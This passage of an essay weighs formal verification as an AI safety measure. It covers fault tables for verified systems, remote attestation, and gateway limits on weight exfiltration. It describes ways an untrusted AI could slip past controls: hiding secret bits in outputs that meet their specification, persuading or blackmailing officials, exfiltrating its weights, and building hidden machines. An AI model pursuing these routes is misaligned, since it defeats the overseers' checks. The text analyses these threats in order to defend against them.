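Kang and Kim note that the environment's monitor did not cover the route through the registry. Attempting a proof might have revealed this gap, because engineers would have had to list every connection, including the registry, to prove that nothing could get out. They would then have had to prove something about the registry's software or write down the assumption that it only delivers packages, which a reviewer could have questioned. But this works only if someone reads the assumptions critically. In SP1's case, the assumption that hid the bug had been public for seven months, marked in a comment as unproved.

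The comparison with verified systems is also a little unfair to OpenAI's engineers, because no published trial has had hundreds of capable agents attack a verified system. The closest is probably the weekend Claude spent testing lean-zip.

### Where the failures fell

The table sorts the reported faults by where they occurred. The third column lists cases where the code met its specification but the specification was wrong.

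| System | Departures from the specification in proved code | Specifications, proofs and proof tools | Unproved code around the proved part | Compiler, runtime or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 0 | Not reported | Small defects | Small defects |
| CompCert (mistranslations) | 0 | 2 | 6 | Not studied |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 5 | 11 | Not studied |
| lean-zip | 0 | Not studied | 1 | 1 |
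| HACL\* | 0 | 2 | Most of the bugs | Not reported |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 4 | 9 | Not reported |
| SP1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Not studied |

The zeros suggest that proofs eliminate the errors they are meant to eliminate. This is less surprising than it may seem, because code that departs from its specification cannot have a valid proof. A nonzero count would have meant that a checker had accepted an invalid proof or that the formal description of a programming language was wrong. Both can happen, as the bugs in Lean's kernel showed, but neither appears to have caused a failure in these systems.

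Most of the known failures were at the boundary, in specifications, tools and connecting code, partly because researchers looked there. Few examined the hardware, so the gaps in the last column are weak evidence about its reliability. Defenders can make the most progress at the boundary because it is usually small and they can test it. Attackers can too, and they have no reason to spend time on the proved part if 1,800 unproved lines are easier to break.

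### Whether the machine in the room is the machine in the proof

In 2024, Dickson pointed out that even a perfect proof about a hardware design cannot show that a particular machine matches that design. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. The buyer can check the proof, but the machine itself may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. A chatbot's users are in a worse position, because the computer is in someone else's building and they cannot tell which program is answering them. Dickson concluded that such guarantees would require intensive and continuous physical inspection, which leading AI companies would probably not accept.

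A laboratory can inspect a chip by removing its layers one by one and photographing the circuits, but this destroys the chip, so inspectors can only examine a sample. If an attacker has altered one machine in a shipment of 10,000, taking 100 apart gives a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Some changes are also hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that someone could sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves its visible layout the same. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope.

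Remote attestation is a way to find out what software a distant machine is running:

1. When the machine starts, a trusted chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed the software.
2. The user sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key.
4. The user checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the program in the proof.

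The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. The signed message can also include the encryption key for the user's connection, which ties the answer to the computer at the other end. This solves much of the chatbot problem, as long as the manufacturer is honest, the signature cannot be forged and the secret key stays secret.

Processors use secret keys to attest which software they are running, and these keys have been stolen more than once. In 2018 researchers extracted them from Intel processors by exploiting a flaw closely related to Meltdown. In 2025 others obtained keys from servers by attaching cheap equipment to them. With a stolen key, an attacker can make any software look like the verified program. Even a genuine attestation only identifies the software and does not show that the hardware runs it correctly.

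To counter physical attacks, Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-evident hardware, with sensors that detect when someone opens or alters a machine and then erase its secret keys. The machine can then no longer pass attestation. Banks already protect encryption keys in a similar way. But the sensors have to detect every way in, and they do not protect against a backdoor that was already there when they were switched on. A false alarm would also erase the keys of a sound machine, and a hospital may not be able to wait for a new ventilator as a laboratory can for a new synthesiser.

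These methods work better together. Inspectors could watch a machine being assembled, record its key and seal the machine, then rely on attestation and the sensors. Occasional checks would replace most of the continuous inspection that Dickson expected. Overseers would still have to trust the inspectors, the sensors and the factory that made the chips.

For some purposes, a proof of each result is enough. A virtual machine like SP1 lets a recipient confirm that a particular program produced a particular answer, whatever computer it ran on, if the equations and the cryptography are sound. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the program. The proof also doesn't cover anything else the computer did, so a server could prove that every answer came from the right program and still send copies of the user's questions to someone else.

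## How much safety a set of narrow guarantees would add

If the more attainable guarantees became widespread, common software libraries could not corrupt memory, encryption code would work exactly as its designers intended, programs would reach only the data they had permission to use, and some chips would run only certified code. These guarantees require no definition of harm and would not change an AI's goals. How much safety they added would depend on whether a dangerous AI, or a person misusing one, needed the protected machines to do damage.

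### The case for starting with infrastructure

Tegmark and Omohundro observe that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. Defenders can therefore guard against those actions without understanding the computations. Some safety requirements are easy to state, such as that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials, and meeting them would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

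A proof can also protect against better attackers, who find flaws that defenders missed when testing and patching, because no attacker can violate a property that really holds. Galois hopes that security may then no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Anthropic gave a similar reason for verifying the 123 libraries, saying that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough.

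A 2015 military trial gives some idea of what narrow guarantees can achieve. Hackers attacked an unmanned helicopter with verified software and failed to disrupt it, even though the engineers had let them into one part of its computer system beforehand. The trial was part of a programme that Kathleen Fisher had started at the US defence research agency DARPA. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Fisher and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services discuss extending this kind of verification from critical software to guardrails for AI agents.

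Even a simple theorem can put a useful limit on an AI. Suppose the AI's weights take up a terabyte, and all data leaving the data centre passes through a gateway that provably lets out at most a gigabyte a day. Sending the weights out that way would take a thousand days, or a hundred if the AI could compress them tenfold. The theorem holds however intelligent the AI is, but a gigabyte a day is more than enough to send instructions to an accomplice.

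### Designs from an AI that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also lets people use designs from an AI they don't trust, as long as each design comes with a proof. Omohundro has suggested that markets of untrusted agents could work this way.

A proof covers only what its specification requires, and a hostile designer can exploit any choice the specification leaves open. For example, a compression program might come with a proof that decompressing a file always gives back the original. Most files have many compressed versions that meet this requirement. A program that handles a secret file and then a public one could choose a compressed version of the public file that encodes part of the secret, without violating its specification. It can hide a thousand bits this way by making a thousand choices between two equally good options.

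Engineers have to think of this channel before they can close it, either by restarting the program with an empty memory for each file or by requiring that its output depend only on the current file.

People can also misuse the arrangement by writing a harmful specification. A critic of the plan pointed out that someone could ask for avionics software that provably flies a plane into any building its operator chooses. The checker would accept that proof like any other, so it matters who decides which specifications a machine will accept.

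### Attacks with many routes and attacks with many steps

Suppose an attacker can enter a network by any of five routes, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw. The attacker has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. Proving two of the routes secure takes a lot of work and lowers this only to 27 per cent.

If an attack needs five steps in a row, and each step has a safeguard that fails 10 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A proof that fully secures any one step stops the attack.

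In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, a terrorist group building a virus needs a design, a synthesiser and a drone, so the attack resembles the one with five steps. However, there may be several ways to complete each step. If ten companies sell DNA, securing nine of them doesn't secure the step. The safeguards may also fail together, for instance if one stolen signing key satisfies all of them.

Dickson gave figures for Mars missions, which face no attacker. About half of them have failed, and he cited an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent. Verification is well worth the money on such an expensive mission. But the other causes of failure don't become more common when the software improves, whereas an attacker who finds one route closed will try the others.

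Some of those routes may be in the verified software itself. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's unstated rules and rarely trigger automated detectors. For example, a website might let any customer read another customer's invoice by changing a number in the address. Nothing crashes and no memory error occurs, so a proof like those for most of the 123 libraries would not rule it out. A proof could rule out the invoice bug, but only after someone had written down who may read which invoice.

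### People and equipment outside the protected set

An AI that cannot break into a laboratory might persuade someone who works there to help it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and they consider it risky to let a small group control anything that could cause a catastrophe. They propose writing the conditions for each dangerous action into secure hardware, so that no individual can waive them.

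Suppose a machine needs signatures from three of five officials, and an AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of them. The AI's chance of getting three signatures is just under 1 per cent. If it can convince all five with the same forged emergency, requiring three signatures is little safer than requiring one.

Other kinds of manipulation don't require a protected machine. Tegmark and Omohundro would require proof that a social media account belongs to a human, but a human can post what an AI has written. An AI could also give bad advice to a minister even if all the software involved worked perfectly.

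Another critic argued that a misaligned AI with good enough robots could build its own machines somewhere hidden, perhaps underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge". His long-term design requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the risk would be highest before that infrastructure existed. He suggested looking for hidden machines with networks of sensors that provably report only a situation specified in advance. Countries might accept such sensors more readily than ordinary surveillance.

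Partial protection helps in the meantime. An AI that can't take over a data centre and has to build its own chip factory needs far more time and material, which gives people more chances to notice. Partial protection helps most against an AI that still depends on other people's computers, and least against one that can get what it wants by talking.

### Machine learning, tools and agents

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can replace generally capable AI. Where learning does better than explicit code, people will keep using learned systems and will have to deal with their risks some other way.

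Omohundro replied that nobody has to give up machine learning. A neural network can run any computation, as long as a gatekeeper checks a proof before the result affects anything. This is a good answer for a network that controls a valve, because someone can specify what the valve must not do. It is much weaker for a network that negotiates contracts or comforts a patient, because a gatekeeper would have little to check. A company that refused to deploy such systems without a proof would lose customers to one that deployed them anyway.

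Ordinary infrastructure has less of a competitive problem. Verified code can even be faster, as Necula and Lee's packet filters were.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that an AI sold as a mere tool will not remain one. Someone can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly describe a robot's situation to it, ask for the best next action as a command, and send that command to the robot.

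The gatekeeper also handles this case if it controls the robot, because each command needs a proof no matter how many times the loop runs. But a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. If a bank's rule limits each transfer to $1,000, a loop can send a million dollars in a thousand transfers. A daily limit for each account prevents this, but the owner of the loop can then spread the transfers over a thousand accounts. The gatekeeper therefore has to track everything that matters to the rule, which may include actions on machines it doesn't control. It also can't stop someone from connecting the tool to a robot that has no gatekeeper.

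### Who would enforce the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan with drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a new drug. Under their plan, society would agree on the safety standards, and the law would require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in enforcement of those standards.

Training a new AI would be an immediate problem, because it means running a network that nobody has verified. The chips would have to block the training run unless someone could prove that nothing harmful would get out of it. One reviewer gave the plan about a 50 per cent chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world agreed to require it, but found it hard to see how the world would agree. Ammann, who directs ARIA's programme, has also become less hopeful about an agreement.

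Enforcement would be easier if dangerous AI needed enormous data centres, which governments can find and regulate. Omohundro made this point himself, but he took recent small models as a sign that even AI running on a phone might eventually be able to cause harm. Regulating every phone would be far more intrusive than regulating a few hundred data centres.

Whoever wrote the rules would also have great power. Tegmark and Omohundro want breaking the rules to be physically impossible, so that compliance doesn't depend on fear of a court. A bad rule would then be as hard to break as a good one, and a government could use the same chips to block software that its opponents need. Under the proposal, rules would change through defined procedures such as votes. A proof can establish that a machine followed the voting procedure, but not that the procedure was fair or that people voted freely. Tegmark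 and Omohundro also warn that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can take over its government.

These objections are serious for hardware that runs only certified code, because that hardware must be nearly universal to prevent misuse. They hardly apply to the other guarantees. A hospital that installs a verified library benefits immediately, whatever other hospitals or countries do.

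### Whether the help came too late

Dickson argued in 2024 that advanced AI would not make the approach workable in time. Experts had spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and formal verification, and strong guarantees about the physical world were still far away. He expected an artificial general intelligence to be about as capable as a human expert, at least initially, so he doubted that adding even very large numbers of them would transform modelling and specification soon. He expected any major help to come with superintelligence, when it would be too late.

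In a reply to the essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro cited several specialists who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate. He believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

Omohundro's forecast about proving theorems was right, and the proofs for the 123 libraries and for Signal show that it mattered for software. Dickson had allowed that AI would probably help with the proofs themselves, so these results do not refute him, but they do weaken one step of his argument. More expert-level labour made an enormous difference to verification, because a shortage of it had kept most software unverified.

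AI's help with modelling and specification has been more uneven. AI agents have translated part of CPython into Lean, and an agent wrote Signal's specifications with human guidance. Yet AI models still often misdescribe real programs. In the benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus discuss, one description of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers, kept old votes that the real program overwrites. No comparable advance has appeared for biology and human behaviour, and more labour helps less when measurements are missing. Dickson's forecast therefore looks too pessimistic about software, but the evidence so far supports it for the threats he cared about most.

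A proof can also come too late because attackers act first. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three months before Anthropic published the library proofs, and those proofs cover builds that few people run. For software, installing verified code on the computers people use may now cause more delay than waiting for a better prover.

Since then, many advocates have focused on cybersecurity. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, as one of its lower-risk bets, verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt them. It recommends other measures for larger programs, such as the Linux kernel (about 40 million lines), and for shorter deadlines. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the work between long-term theory and applying current AI to important practical problems. *What Happens When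 the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) calls for making mathematical verification a national mission.

Critics no longer spend much time on whether AI can write the proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but thinks people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. The phrase means less when a program's correctness is harder to define, as with a user interface.

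### A proof beside other evidence

Engineers in many industries write a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes formal verification as one kind of evidence, alongside expert judgement and exercises that explore how a system might fail. Reviewers should check a proof's soundness, its model and whether it covers what matters. When they review expert judgement, they should look for a diverse group of experts who explain their reasoning and state their uncertainty.

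A safety case for the data centre might claim that the AI cannot get its weights out within a month. The proof about the gateway would support only one part of it:

| What must be true | Evidence | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway lets out at most a gigabyte a day | Proof | The model of the processor is wrong |
| The gateway is running the verified program | Remote attestation | An attacker has stolen the chip's key |
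| No connection bypasses the gateway | Inspection and network tests | Inspectors miss a wireless device |
| No employee carries the weights out | Vetting, searches and expert judgement | The AI persuades an engineer |
| A month's worth of data cannot contain the weights | Measurements and expert judgement | Someone finds a much better way to compress them |

The claim needs all five. If the proof is already good, another week of inspections may add more safety than another week of work on the proof. The proof still makes the inspectors' work easier, because they can look for connections that bypass the gateway instead of guessing how its software handles every possible message.

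Formal verification can mislead if people focus on what they can prove. Memory safety, unlike an engineer's resistance to persuasion, has an exact definition and a clear measure of progress. A company might spend its whole safety budget on the software and truthfully report that it had verified every line, even though it had done nothing to help its engineers resist persuasion.

Calling a whole program "verified" can also mislead, so Keles wants people to name the properties they verified instead. When proofs took years of expert work, researchers had their reputations at stake, and other experts reviewed what the theorems meant. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those reviewers can handle. A bug report is easier for a person to check than a claim of verification, because the person can run the program and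 see the failure.

A valid proof can increase the total risk if it leads people to give the AI more freedom. If a proof halves the chance that any one action causes harm, but the operators then let the AI take ten times as many actions, they should expect five times as much harm. This matters in practice because ARIA hopes guarantees will allow AI to work in areas that now need human oversight at every step. Whether that is wise depends on how many possible harms the guarantees cover and on what the human overseers were catching.

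Conditions also change after the proof is finished. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, used a mathematical proof in the tradition of Gödel to argue for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. This argument is compatible with proving particular properties. A verified gateway doesn't need a patch for a flaw that the proof rules out, but its owners still have to watch for new connections that bypass it.

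Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't happen. Threat modelling and proof work well together if the list comes first. Engineers can then look for theorems about the items that have precise definitions, while keeping on the list the threats that nobody has a theorem about, such as an engineer being persuaded by the AI.
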